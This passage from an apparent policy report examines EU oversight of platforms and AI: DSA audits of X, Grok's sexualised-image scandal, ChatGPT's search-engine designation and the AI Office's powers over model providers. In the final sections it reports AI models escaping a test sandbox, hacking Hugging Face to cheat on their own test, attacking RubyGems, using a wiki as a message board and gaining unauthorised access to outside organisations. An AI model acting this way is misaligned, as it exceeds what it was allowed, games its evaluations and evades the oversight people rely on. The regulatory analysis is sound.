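That is a fair defence of the first round. A private firm that invented its own meaning for "systemic risk" would invite a dispute with its client, and two firms might well define it differently. The Commission can also fill the gaps. KPMG expects the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors to become the main benchmark for that duty, and the decision against X spelled out much of what researchers' access requires.

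The defence gets weaker with each round of audits, though, and it never justified disclosing so little about methods. An auditor doesn't need guidance from Brussels to report how many accounts it tested, for how long, and what it found. The regulation already requires auditors to describe their methods and justify their samples.

Vague law also cannot explain why auditors miss things that others find. FTI Consulting concluded in 2024 that X gave researchers proper access to public data, as Scott reported. The Commission had already preliminarily found that X did not, and it later fined X for the breach.

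AI developers also write their own definitions of what makes a model dangerous and which safeguards are sufficient. Outside reviews, such as the evaluation group METR's review of Anthropic, have so far depended on the company's agreement. A law that made audits compulsory but left the definitions to developers would repeat the DSA's mistake with more at stake. An inspectorate should publish its minimum tests and pass marks before the first audit and require auditors to report results in one format. It should also choose each company's auditor and pay them from a fee on the industry, so that auditors don't risk losing a client by giving a negative opinion.

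## X's change of auditor

An auditor that gives a negative opinion can lose the client, and the first two audits of X are the closest thing to a public example under the DSA. In 2024 FTI Consulting found that X had failed to meet two of the DSA's duties on systemic risk. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on both and hired another firm, BDO, for the next audit. BDO gave no verdict on either duty.

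### FTI's negative opinions

FTI Consulting started work in March 2024, three months after the Commission opened proceedings against X over the same duties and several others. It finished its report, *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), at the end of August. FTI was not especially harsh. On Article 34(1), the basic duty to assess risks, it gave X a "positive with comments" conclusion and complained only that X had finished its first assessment late.

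The first negative opinion concerned Article 34(2), which requires a company to consider how its recommender systems, advertising and other practices affect each risk. FTI concluded that X's process "is not robust enough and is not appropriately assessing risks". For the sale of illegal goods, X had listed five risks and five countermeasures without linking any countermeasure to a particular risk, and had then halved its risk rating. X also told FTI that it had assessed its data practices in a separate document, which FTI never saw.

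The second concerned Article 35(1), the duty to reduce the risks. X judged its protections by how much harmful content users reported after its own systems had missed it. That is a poor measure because reports fall both when harmful posts become rarer and when users stop reporting them. FTI wrote that methods for checking effectiveness "did not seem to be understood or regarded as relevant".

These opinions have weaknesses. FTI relied on documents and interviews and did not test what users saw. It could not interview some of the staff it needed, and X supplied limited and partly redacted evidence. FTI based part of its opinion on Article 35(1) on this lack of evidence, although under the Commission's rules missing evidence should lead to no verdict. It also graded X on every measure listed in the article, although the law presents them only as options. FTI's criticism of how X measured effectiveness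 is much better supported, because X itself had described the method.

### X's reply

A month later, X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) responded to 37 findings. X accepted many of the recommendations. For example, it repaired its contact pages and promised to publish the accuracy of its content moderation for each language.

X gave the same answer on Articles 34(2) and 35(1) and on two findings about its advertising archive, saying that it "does not intend to implement the auditor's recommendations and will await the EC's decision". X argued that the law was unclear, that the Commission's decision might settle its meaning, and that FTI's findings might conflict with that decision. X wrote "Not applicable" in the part of the form for alternative measures.

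The DSA allows a company to decline recommendations if it gives reasons. X's reasons are somewhat persuasive for expensive changes, such as the stronger age checks FTI recommended, because X would not want to build a system that the Commission might later reject. But FTI also recommended that X set a goal for each protection, collect data and test whether the protection worked. It is hard to imagine the Commission forbidding this. The wait for the Commission's decision also had no end date. In December 2025, two years after opening the case, the Commission had still not decided whether X had broken its risk duties, according to the DSA Observatory.

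### BDO's audit

BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers August 2024 to June 2025. BDO withheld a conclusion on ten provisions, all of them under investigation by the Commission. The table compares how BDO and FTI treated some of the main duties.

| Duty | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 | Commission, by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks (Article 34(1)) | Positive with comments | No conclusion | No decision |
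| Consider recommender systems and other factors (Article 34(2)) | Negative | No conclusion | No decision |
| Keep the documents behind the assessment (Article 34(3)) | No conclusion, because X did not supply them | Passed | Not part of the case |
| Reduce the risks (Article 35(1)) | Negative | No conclusion | No decision |
| Keep a searchable advertising archive (Article 39(1)) | Positive with comments | No conclusion | Breach |
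| Give researchers public data (Article 40(12)) | Found access adequate | No conclusion | Breach |

BDO reasoned that the proceedings showed X might not be complying, but that it lacked documents explaining the Commission's concerns. It therefore could not identify every risk or design suitable tests.

This is difficult to accept for half of the ten provisions. The Commission had sent X preliminary findings on its checkmarks, advertising archive and researcher access in July 2024, before BDO's audit period began. X therefore had the Commission's reasoning on those subjects, and the DSA required it to give its auditor all relevant data. Confidentiality terms may have restricted what X could share, but BDO did not cite them as its reason.

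BDO called its overall opinion "Negative (Qualified)", although it had not given a negative opinion on any individual duty. It added that the result would have been "Positive with comments" without the ten provisions, and X (2025) repeated this in its reply.

Some of its favourable opinions are also weak:

- BDO passed 14 provisions with comments after checking only the design of X's procedures, because no occasion to apply them had been reported. One was the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. An absence of such cases over ten months is surprising on a service of X's size, though X may have suspended those users under its own terms instead.
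- It attached no recommendations to those 14 opinions, although the DSA requires them for anything short of a positive. X had nothing to carry out.
- It had to assess whether X had hired an independent and competent auditor, and so gave a positive opinion on its own appointment.
- It also passed X's handling of earlier recommendations, on the ground that X had set out measures for any non-compliance found. X had set out none for FTI's two negative opinions on systemic risk.

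Surprisingly, the two audits found no request to X under Article 40 to explain its algorithms between August 2023 and June 2025, so the Commission's demands to X in January 2025 presumably rested on its other powers.

### Why auditors withhold verdicts

BDO was following advice from the European Contact Group, a coalition of large audit firms that includes BDO, EY, Deloitte and KPMG. In a position paper described by the DSA Observatory, the group said auditors should often withhold a conclusion on an obligation the Commission is already investigating. In the first round of audits, auditors withheld a conclusion (a "disclaimer of opinion") on Articles 34 and 35 for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

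The gaps went beyond those two articles. By Holznagel's count, EY left out 14 provisions for Facebook and KPMG left out six for TikTok.

The auditors argue that the Commission may hold evidence that they have not seen and that would change their verdict. They also worry about liability, since a company or regulator might blame an auditor whose positive opinion the Commission later contradicts. FTI's experience shows that the worry about evidence is realistic. It found X's researcher access adequate and passed the advertising archive with comments, and the Commission then fined X over both. On the archive, though, FTI had the evidence it needed. It passed X despite noting that searches covered only one country at a time and were too difficult for the average user.

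Holznagel argues that the DSA gives auditors no right to skip a provision because of an investigation. He rejects three possible defences. Confidentiality allows a company to black out parts of the public version, but does not excuse the auditor from doing the work. Lack of cooperation might be an excuse, but EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. No auditor had relied on the right against self-incrimination, which is weak for companies and would at most protect them from fines. Holznagel also thinks an open investigation should give an auditor the reasonable doubts that make direct tests compulsory.

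Article 37(5) is a better defence for the auditors than any of these. It provides for cases in which an auditor is "unable" to reach an opinion, and requires an explanation. But an auditor with full access to the company's staff, data and systems can judge what it finds there. Financial auditors regularly sign the accounts of companies that face lawsuits, and describe the uncertainty in a note. A DSA auditor could likewise give an opinion on the evidence it had and state that the Commission might have more.

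The practice also removes the most important duties from the audit. KPMG found that the Commission's requests for information concentrated on Articles 34 and 35, so formal investigations are likely to focus on them too. If auditors keep withholding verdicts until the courts have heard every appeal, the duties in those articles could go without an audit opinion for years.

### The Commission's response

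According to the DSA Observatory, the Commission had not formally addressed the disclaimers by December 2025. Because it had not said whether an investigation justifies a disclaimer, the Contact Group's advice remained the working rule for auditors.

The Commission has been stricter about the audit that follows its fine. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a plan that gives X six months from July 2026 to improve its advertising archive and researcher access. An independent auditor must then check the changes, and X must carry out every recommendation, so it cannot decline them as it did in 2024. The board of national regulators judged both the audit arrangements and the plan as a whole insufficient, but the Commission accepted the plan after clarifying several points. The Commission did not say in its announcement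 who would choose the auditor, and the plan does not cover the systemic risk duties on which FTI and X disagreed.

The third round of audits should show whether auditors still withhold verdicts during investigations. TikTok and Meta will be the most informative cases. Both have now received preliminary findings on some duties, so their auditors can no longer easily claim not to know the Commission's reasoning on those subjects.

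### The incentive to please the client

The DSA Observatory found that only X and AliExpress changed auditors among the 19 services that had published two rounds of audits by late 2025. AliExpress's first auditor, KPMG, had withheld its opinion on the risk duties. X's first auditor, FTI, was the only auditor in the first round to give negative opinions on those duties.

X gave no reason for the change in its 2025 reply. It may have wanted a lower price or a firm that used the same auditing standard as its competitors' auditors, so this one case doesn't prove that X replaced FTI because of its findings. But other auditors can see that the only firm to fail a client on systemic risk has lost that client. Solarova and colleagues use "audit capture" for the danger that financial dependence on a platform will bias its auditor.

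Invented numbers can illustrate the incentive. Suppose a firm earns a profit of €1 million a year from an audit and expects to keep the client for five more years. If a negative opinion makes losing the client 40 percentage points more likely, it costs the firm €2 million on average. If regulators or courts catch one undeserved positive opinion in ten, the penalty would have to exceed €20 million for the honest opinion to be cheaper.

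The risk of a penalty currently looks small. BDO names the Commission among the intended readers, but states that, as far as the law permits, it "does not accept or assume responsibility to anyone other than X".

### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it would change | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator appoints the auditor | The company could not hire a more lenient firm | The regulator must run the selection and answer for bad choices, and auditors may try to please it instead |
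| Companies pay into a common fund | No auditor would depend on one client's payments | New legislation, and disputes over each company's share |
| Fixed terms | The company could not drop an auditor after a bad report | An incompetent auditor would be harder to remove |
| Compulsory rotation | No firm could count on keeping a client for long | Each new auditor must learn a complicated system from the beginning |
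| Liability for negligent audits | A careless positive opinion could become expensive | Higher fees, and probably more disclaimers |

Rotation is the weakest of these measures on its own. X changed its auditor, and the second audit revealed less than the first. Three members of the Contact Group carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, so compulsory rotation would mostly move companies between firms that follow the same advice. A common fund would also do little if companies still chose who received the money. The fund could build on the supervisory fee, but that fee has already led to years of litigation.

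Liability needs careful design because fear of it already encourages auditors to issue disclaimers. The law could punish an auditor for failing to carry out required tests, but protect one that did the tests and reached a reasonable conclusion that the Commission later disputed. Clear criteria would also help. The audit firm Forvis Mazars argued that the Commission or an independent body should set them.

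A fixed term would have made the most direct difference here. Under a three-year appointment, FTI would have returned in 2025 to check whether X had acted on its findings. The term should not be renewable, because an auditor hoping for renewal would have a reason to become more lenient as the term neared its end.

The Commission could act on some of this without new legislation. Holznagel suggests it could treat an inadequate audit as the company's own breach of Article 37, question whether the auditor is qualified, or revise the audit rules. Revised rules could bar auditors from disclaiming an opinion solely because an investigation is open, and could require a new auditor to follow up each of its predecessor's negative findings.

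An AI inspectorate that writes its own law can go further. It should choose and pay the auditors itself, appoint each one for a single fixed term, and let no company dismiss an auditor without the inspectorate's consent. Finding auditors will be harder, since few organisations can test advanced AI models and many of them will want other work from the same developers. Solarova and colleagues mention state-funded audit bodies as an overlooked alternative. Such a body would not depend on the companies for business, but it would have to compete with them for staff, which ECAT has already found difficult.

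## Grok and ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The investigation that led BDO to withhold its verdicts on X began in December 2023 as a case about a social network and now also covers generative AI. EU legislators adopted the DSA shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and wrote no rules specifically for chatbots. The Commission has nevertheless applied the law to Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, because X built it into its service, and to ChatGPT, because it searches the web.

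### X's changing recommender system

To find out how X ranks posts, the Commission told it on 17 January 2025 to hand over internal documents about its recommender system and recent changes to it by 15 February, and asked for access to some of X's commercial APIs, according to Silicon Republic's *EU demands internal documents from X over DSA probe*. That day it also ordered X to preserve information about future changes to the algorithm until the end of 2025, as JURIST's *European Commission requests information from X under the Digital Services Act* (2025) reported.

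Internal documents describe how the company believes its algorithm works, and API access can let investigators collect posts and check which ones actually spread. The preservation order addresses the risk that a company will replace its software before anyone has finished examining it.

A year later, X had announced a switch to a recommender system based on Grok, and the Commission extended its investigation to cover the change, IT-Online reported. As far as the public record shows, the Commission has made no finding on either the old system or the new one. Its December 2025 fine did not concern the feed, so after almost three years the public still doesn't know what the internal documents revealed about it.

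### Grok's images

X has used Grok since 2024 to generate text and images and to add context to users' posts, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). In late 2025 and early 2026, users could have Grok edit photos of real people to make them appear undressed. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

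The European Commission opened a new investigation into X on 26 January 2026 (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service. It is also examining whether X sent the Commission a separate risk assessment before launching functions that would have a critical impact on those risks. The Commission said the risks "seem to have materialised".

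The TikTok Lite case also involved a missing assessment, which made it quick, but Grok is built much more deeply into X than the rewards programme was into TikTok. The Grok investigation was still open in early December, more than ten months after it began.

The Commission can draw heavily on X's own reports. Vergnolle found that none of X's three yearly risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread on the platform a "low risk item". X treated the protection of minors mainly as a matter of checking ages and controlling minors' access, which does not protect a child whose photo someone else uploads.

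Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and identified three variants of Grok. On her analysis, Grok is either part of X's service or a "related system", a term in Article 34 that extends the risk assessment beyond the service itself. X might still argue that Grok is a separate product. Vergnolle wants the Commission to define "related system" so that companies can't leave integrated products out. This is the right priority, because an auditor who checks only the risks listed in a company's report could miss a product that the report omits.

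Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents that Vergnolle cites from the Washington Post. Staffing figures like this are some of the most telling evidence, and understanding them takes no technical skill. An inspectorate could ask every developer for the size of its safety team before testing anything.

### Is ChatGPT a search engine?

In Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, a Commission source said that ChatGPT resembles a search engine because it can direct users to websites. The source added that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been integrated into a social network, as Grok is.

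The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million monthly EU users of its search function, up from 120.4 million in October 2025. Both figures were far above the threshold of 45 million, but the designation came ten months after the October figure because the Commission first had to decide what kind of service ChatGPT was.

The DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argues from the words "any format" that a composed answer counts as a result, as a list of links does. Tobias Mast, who studies media regulation at Germany's Leibniz Institute for Media Research, makes the same point in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* (2026) and adds that many people use chatbots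 as search engines. He calls the classification defensible and expects other chatbots with search functions to follow once they have enough users.

At launch, ChatGPT answered from what its model had learned in training. It now searches the web automatically when a question requires it and links to its sources, as Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) explains in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*. OpenAI did not contest the Commission's description of ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the company had treated it as one in its transparency reports since 2024.

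The main argument against the classification is that an intermediary carries other people's content, while a chatbot also writes its own. Mast acknowledges that some DSA rules therefore fit ChatGPT imperfectly, and that chatbots don't give a source for everything they use. The Verfassungsblog article argues that ChatGPT is nonetheless a hosting service because it stores users' feedback. This argument is weak, since almost any website with user accounts stores something its users typed. No court had interpreted the definition for generative AI when the article appeared in February.

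Calling ChatGPT a platform would have caused more problems. The Commission designated Reddit and Roblox as platforms because their users spread content to the public, whereas ChatGPT normally answers one person. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, adds that platform law protects companies from liability for what their users upload. Applying that protection to a chatbot would imply that the model's output is someone else's content.

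The search-engine label is a reasonable reading of the law but a fragile basis for supervising AI, because it would not cover a chatbot with 200 million European users and no web search. An AI inspectorate's founding law should name the models and services it covers, so that the inspectorate's jurisdiction doesn't depend on one feature.

### The search function or the whole product

OpenAI counts only people who use ChatGPT's search function, but many conversations involve no search. Stan cites Politico's interpretation that the designation leaves most of these conversations uncovered. The DSA should apply when someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but it may not apply when the same person discusses whom to vote for, even though that conversation could also contain misinformation.

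Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for a broader reading. In their view, the designation does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and the chat function may be a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. They also mention that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not its messaging service, though this seems to favour the narrow reading. A cross-party group of EU lawmakers has asked the Commission whether ChatGPT's search and chat functions are one service or two, according to MLex.

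The narrow reading would be very hard to apply. Because ChatGPT determines when to search, the same question could fall under the DSA one time and not the next. OpenAI could also reduce its legal duties by making the model search less often, which might well make its answers less accurate. The broader reading avoids both problems, and the Commission may have to settle the meaning of "related system" in the Grok case anyway.

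The European Commission says the new duties apply from January 2027, although some news reports gave earlier dates. Mast points out that nothing happens automatically if OpenAI misses the deadline.

### What an audit of ChatGPT would have to test

OpenAI must also hire an auditor, whose first report is due by January 2028. An auditor of a ranked feed can record which videos an account received and watch them again. A chatbot, however, generates a new answer each time, usually with some randomness in the choice of words, so two people who ask the same question can get different advice. The answer may also depend on the earlier conversation, what ChatGPT has stored about the user, and whether it searched the web.

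A single acceptable answer is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply to a question about self-harm with probability *p* = 1/1,000, independently on each attempt. The chance of seeing no dangerous replies in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An auditor who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing none, and needs roughly 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If each of the 159.1 million users asked the question once, about 159,000 would get a dangerous reply.

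The auditor would also have to vary the wording, language and length of the conversations, because a model that handles a blunt question well might fail after an hour of friendly talk. Testing 50 scenarios in each of the EU's 24 official languages, with 3,000 attempts per scenario in each language, would take 3.6 million conversations. Software can run them, but people could review only a sample, so another model would have to grade most of the answers and the auditor would have to check its grading.

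The result would be a failure rate, but the DSA does not set a maximum acceptable rate. If OpenAI sets its own limit, the audit will have the same weakness that critics found in the platform audits.

Frequent updates create more work for auditors. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* points out that generative AI changes quickly through new models and features, and that there is little guidance on assessing it. A model tested in spring 2027 may no longer be in use when the audit report comes out. KPMG had similar trouble keeping up with TikTok's feed.

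OpenAI should therefore keep a working copy of each version, along with its safety filters and standing instructions, so that the auditor can run the same tests on every version. The January 2025 order to X is a partial precedent. It required X to preserve information about future changes to its algorithm, but not a copy that investigators could run.

MLex asked how much the DSA's duties, which include assessing critical new functions before launch, could delay new models in Europe. Fully assessing every small update would cause long delays for little benefit. It would be much faster to run a fixed set of automated tests on every update and do a full assessment only when the results change markedly or the model gains a new ability.

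Other risks arise in training, before the product has any users. A feed may promote a harmful video that someone else made, but a chatbot generates harmful advice itself. That advice may come from its training data, from the ratings used to teach it which answers people like, or from gaps in its safety training. If the chatbot consistently favours one political party, tests can reveal the pattern but can't easily show which of these caused it. To find the cause, auditors need records of how OpenAI chose and filtered its data, what behaviour it rewarded, and which problems its own tests found before release. They should also compare those tests with real use in the EU, which Mast says checks should cover.

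Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that Article 34 allows scrutiny of the whole process, from the training data to how ChatGPT ranks and cites sources. This would include ChatGPT's effect on media pluralism, because its choice of sources affects which publishers get readers. The same model writes the answers whether or not it has searched, so an audit that left out training would miss a likely source of the faults it was meant to find. OpenAI could still object that a designation for search doesn't extend to everything its model learned.

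Even the simpler duties need to be adapted to chatbots. Olaizola Rosenblat suggests that switching off ChatGPT's memory and using a temporary chat might satisfy the duty to offer a recommender option without profiling. But a user may reveal an illness, a job and a political opinion in a single conversation, and ChatGPT will use all three in its next answer. It would be absurd to bar ChatGPT from using earlier parts of the same conversation, so the auditor should check whether anything from a temporary chat affects later conversations.

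The DSA's advertising rules are harder to apply to ChatGPT. OpenAI began showing ads under ChatGPT's answers in 31 markets a week before the designation. Advertisers supply "context hints", which describe the conversations where they want their ads to appear. The DSA requires OpenAI's public archive to show how advertisers target groups of people, but the company could argue that the hints describe conversations, not people. Olaizola Rosenblat wants the Commission to require disclosure of the hints, which makes sense because the public should know whether a company can pay to appear beside conversations about particular symptoms.

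### Overlap with the AI Act

The DSA applies to a service with many users, while the AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models apply to the underlying model. Mast hopes the two laws will complement each other, with the AI Act dealing with risks in the model and the DSA with how people use the service. He also warns that regulators still need a workable boundary between them.

In practice many risks fall on both sides. If a model will help plan a cyberattack, for example, the weakness is in the model, but the harm may reach the public through ChatGPT. Recital 118 of the AI Act offers a partial solution. Where a designated platform or search engine contains an AI model, the DSA's risk rules apply, and regulators should presume that the company has met the corresponding AI Act duties unless significant risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. This saves the company from writing the same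 report twice. The presumption is less convincing if the DSA assessment covers only ChatGPT's search function, because OpenAI could then get credit under the AI Act for an assessment that left out most of the product.

The Grok case is an example of the DSA and the AI Act overlapping on a single harm. An AI Act ban on "nudification" tools took effect in early December 2026, almost a year after the scandal on X. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced the ones it had. The ban adds to the DSA by prohibiting a kind of tool outright, whereas the DSA case depends on how well X assessed and reduced the risks. But it doesn't excuse slow enforcement of a DSA duty that already applied when users were making the images.

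OpenAI will answer to the Commission under both the DSA and the AI Act. That should make it easier to combine expertise, but not necessarily evidence. The DSA limits the use of Article 40 data, so a DSA team that found a dangerous fault in ChatGPT's model might not be free to pass the underlying data to the AI Office, which might have to request it again. An inspectorate responsible for both models and services would need explicit permission to use evidence from one inspection in the other.

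## The AI Office's first months of supervising AI models

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and it exercises them through the AI Office. Days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models, including its flagship Sol, had broken out of a secure test environment (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The models used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet. They then hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to cheat on their own test.

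The new powers made Brussels the world's top AI regulator, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). In the four months since, the AI Office has sent questions to more than 30 companies. As far as the public record shows, it has not yet used its power to test a model.

### The powers in the law

The AI Act uses "provider" for a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. Every provider must document its model, give certain information to firms that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Their providers must assess and reduce these risks, secure the models against attack, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Commission's examples of these risks,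 quoted by Fortune (2026), include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents that providers must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. Each request must include its purpose, its deadline and the fines for misleading answers (European Commission, *Article 91*). A provider's lawyers may reply for it, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

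The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if the information obtained under Article 91 is not enough to judge compliance, or if the office wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Commission can demand access to the model through APIs or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Before requesting information or access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards.

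Article 90 lets the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, prompt an evaluation. The panel can send the office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, but the office can also start an evaluation without one.

Under Article 93 the Commission can order a company to meet its duties or reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that a structured dialogue normally comes before such an order, in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission may make binding. Under Article 101 the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

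| Power | AI Act, over model providers | DSA, over designated services |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents and answers | Article 91 | Articles 40 and 67 |
| Examine the technology | Article 92: APIs, source code and other technical means | Articles 40, 69 and 72: databases and algorithms, with explanations |
| Use outside experts | Yes, for evaluations | Yes, for inspections and monitoring |
| Interview people | No separate power | Article 68, if they consent |
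| Enter premises | Not under the rules for models | Article 69 |
| Require a yearly independent audit | No | Article 37 |
| Order interim measures | Yes, under the implementing rules | Article 70 |
| Accept binding commitments | Article 93 | Article 71 |
| Take the product off the market | Article 93, by the Commission itself | Temporary block, through a court |
| Minimum time to answer preliminary findings | 21 days | 14 days |
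| Highest fine for a breach | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 6% of turnover |
| Highest fine for misleading answers | The same as for a breach | 1% of turnover |

The AI Act provides better technical access and gives the Commission a stronger final sanction, while the DSA provides better routine checks and better access to people and buildings. The AI Act does not require yearly audits, so nobody outside the company is legally required to examine a model, though the AI Office can choose to.

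### What an evaluation may involve

Article 92 mentions source code but not model weights. The detailed rules fill that gap. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It allows the Commission to request:

- access through APIs, or the internal access that the company's own employees have;
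- source code and model weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while an evaluator is using it.

Evaluators can learn different things from each kind of access. Through a public API, they see the model with its safety filters on. With employee-level access, they may be able to use a version without the filters to find out what the model can do without them. With the weights, specialists can look for the internal causes of a behaviour or retrain the model to see how easy its safeguards are to remove.

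The rules also let the Commission set minimum speeds for its access, which matters because measuring a rare failure takes thousands of attempts. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, so that the developer can't train its next model on the test questions. But inspectors working through an API can't easily confirm that the logging is off, so for the most sensitive tests they would need to examine the hosting system too, or run the model on hardware they control.

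The Commission chooses the independent experts, whereas under the DSA the company chooses its own auditor. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Under the detailed rules, such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert, which is probably sensible because few organisations can test advanced models. The company may object to an expert, but the objection ends the appointment only if it proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not qualify.

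The procedure for fines follows the DSA's fairly closely but is somewhat stricter. A company's written reply to preliminary findings may not exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes of evidence. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the unredacted file, and the Commission can require them to read it at its own offices. This would help keep a description of how to defeat a model's safeguards out of ordinary correspondence, which a foreign legislature might subpoena.

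The Commission's power to order interim measures before it opens proceedings has a weaker legal basis. The implementing regulation allows such measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie breach. But the articles on which the regulation is based require the Commission to set out arrangements for evaluations and procedures for fines. A company facing such an order could argue that the Commission gave itself a new power in the wrong kind of legal act. Meta and TikTok won their case over DSA fees with a similar argument.

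### Whether inspectors can enter the building

The chapter of the Act on model providers gives the AI Office no right to enter premises. Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5* lists the chapter's seven articles, 88 to 94, and none of them concerns inspections. The detailed rules require the company to provide access to hosting infrastructure, which it could do remotely, but they do not entitle officials to arrive unannounced.

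The Digital Omnibus, an amending law published on EUR-Lex in July 2026, added a right of entry elsewhere in the Act. Under the new Article 75a, AI Office officials may enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. During the negotiations, Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act* compared the inspection powers in the member states' draft to those in competition law.

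Article 75a applies to AI systems, meaning finished products, not to the models inside them. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 75* puts two main groups of systems under the AI Office: those whose developer also made the underlying model, and those that are part of a service designated under the DSA. ChatGPT belongs to both. The AI Office could therefore enter OpenAI's European offices to check whether ChatGPT breaks the rules for AI systems, such as the ban on certain practices, but it could not use the same power to check whether OpenAI had properly assessed the model's systemic risks.

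The distinction between ChatGPT and its underlying model is artificial for a company that makes both, and officials investigating ChatGPT might well come across documents about the model. A court would probably have to decide whether they could use those documents in a case about the model. The Omnibus addresses the exchange of evidence with the DSA team in a recital (an explanatory passage before the articles). Information obtained under one law is to be used to enforce the other only if the company agrees. The company can therefore stop the AI Office from using what DSA investigators learn about ChatGPT.

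The right of entry is also limited to premises in the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that keep most of their engineers and computers elsewhere. Inspectors can reach far more of a European developer such as France's Mistral, so the power falls most heavily on the companies least likely to have the most dangerous models.

### Questions, from August to November

| Date in 2026 | Event |
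|---|---|
| 2 August | Enforcement powers begin |
| 10 August | Rules on evaluations come into force |
| 24 August | AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| 7 September | Commission confirms that OpenAI has filed an incident report |
| 10 September | News that the EU's cybersecurity agency has access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest models |
| 11 September | Commission says publicly that it could recall models |
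| 9 October | News that the Commission has demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by AI |
| November | Commission sends both companies further questions |

The AI Office sent its first requests for information three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, describes them from the companies' side in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He says supervision had been very cooperative until then. The AI Office now expected developers to have drafted their documents, appointed an EU representative, and either signed the voluntary code of practice or met its requirements another way. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

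The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under the DSA, a simple request is the milder kind, with no specific fine for failing to reply on time. Article 91 of the AI Act makes no such distinction and requires companies to supply what the Commission requests. A developer that took the title to mean a reply was optional would run a considerable risk.

Cornelißen reports more than 30 recipients and two strands of requests, one on safety and security and the other on copyright and transparency. The requests went mainly to companies that were not already in informal contact with the AI Office. In September the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner in charge of technology, said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to the providers of the most advanced models around the world. OpenAI and Anthropic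 may have received the general questions in August and questions about their own incidents later.

On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later the Commission said that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, declined to say when the report had arrived. The date matters because the law requires prompt reporting, and The Next Web had reported that OpenAI's leaders knew about the incident weeks before confirming it. On 11 September researchers described how OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a library of software packages, in May. That day Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models.

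dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded answers from both companies by early October. The questions concerned two incidents from the summer, the attack on Hugging Face and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. Its requests covered security (including whether models run in environments they can't break out of), external evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models.

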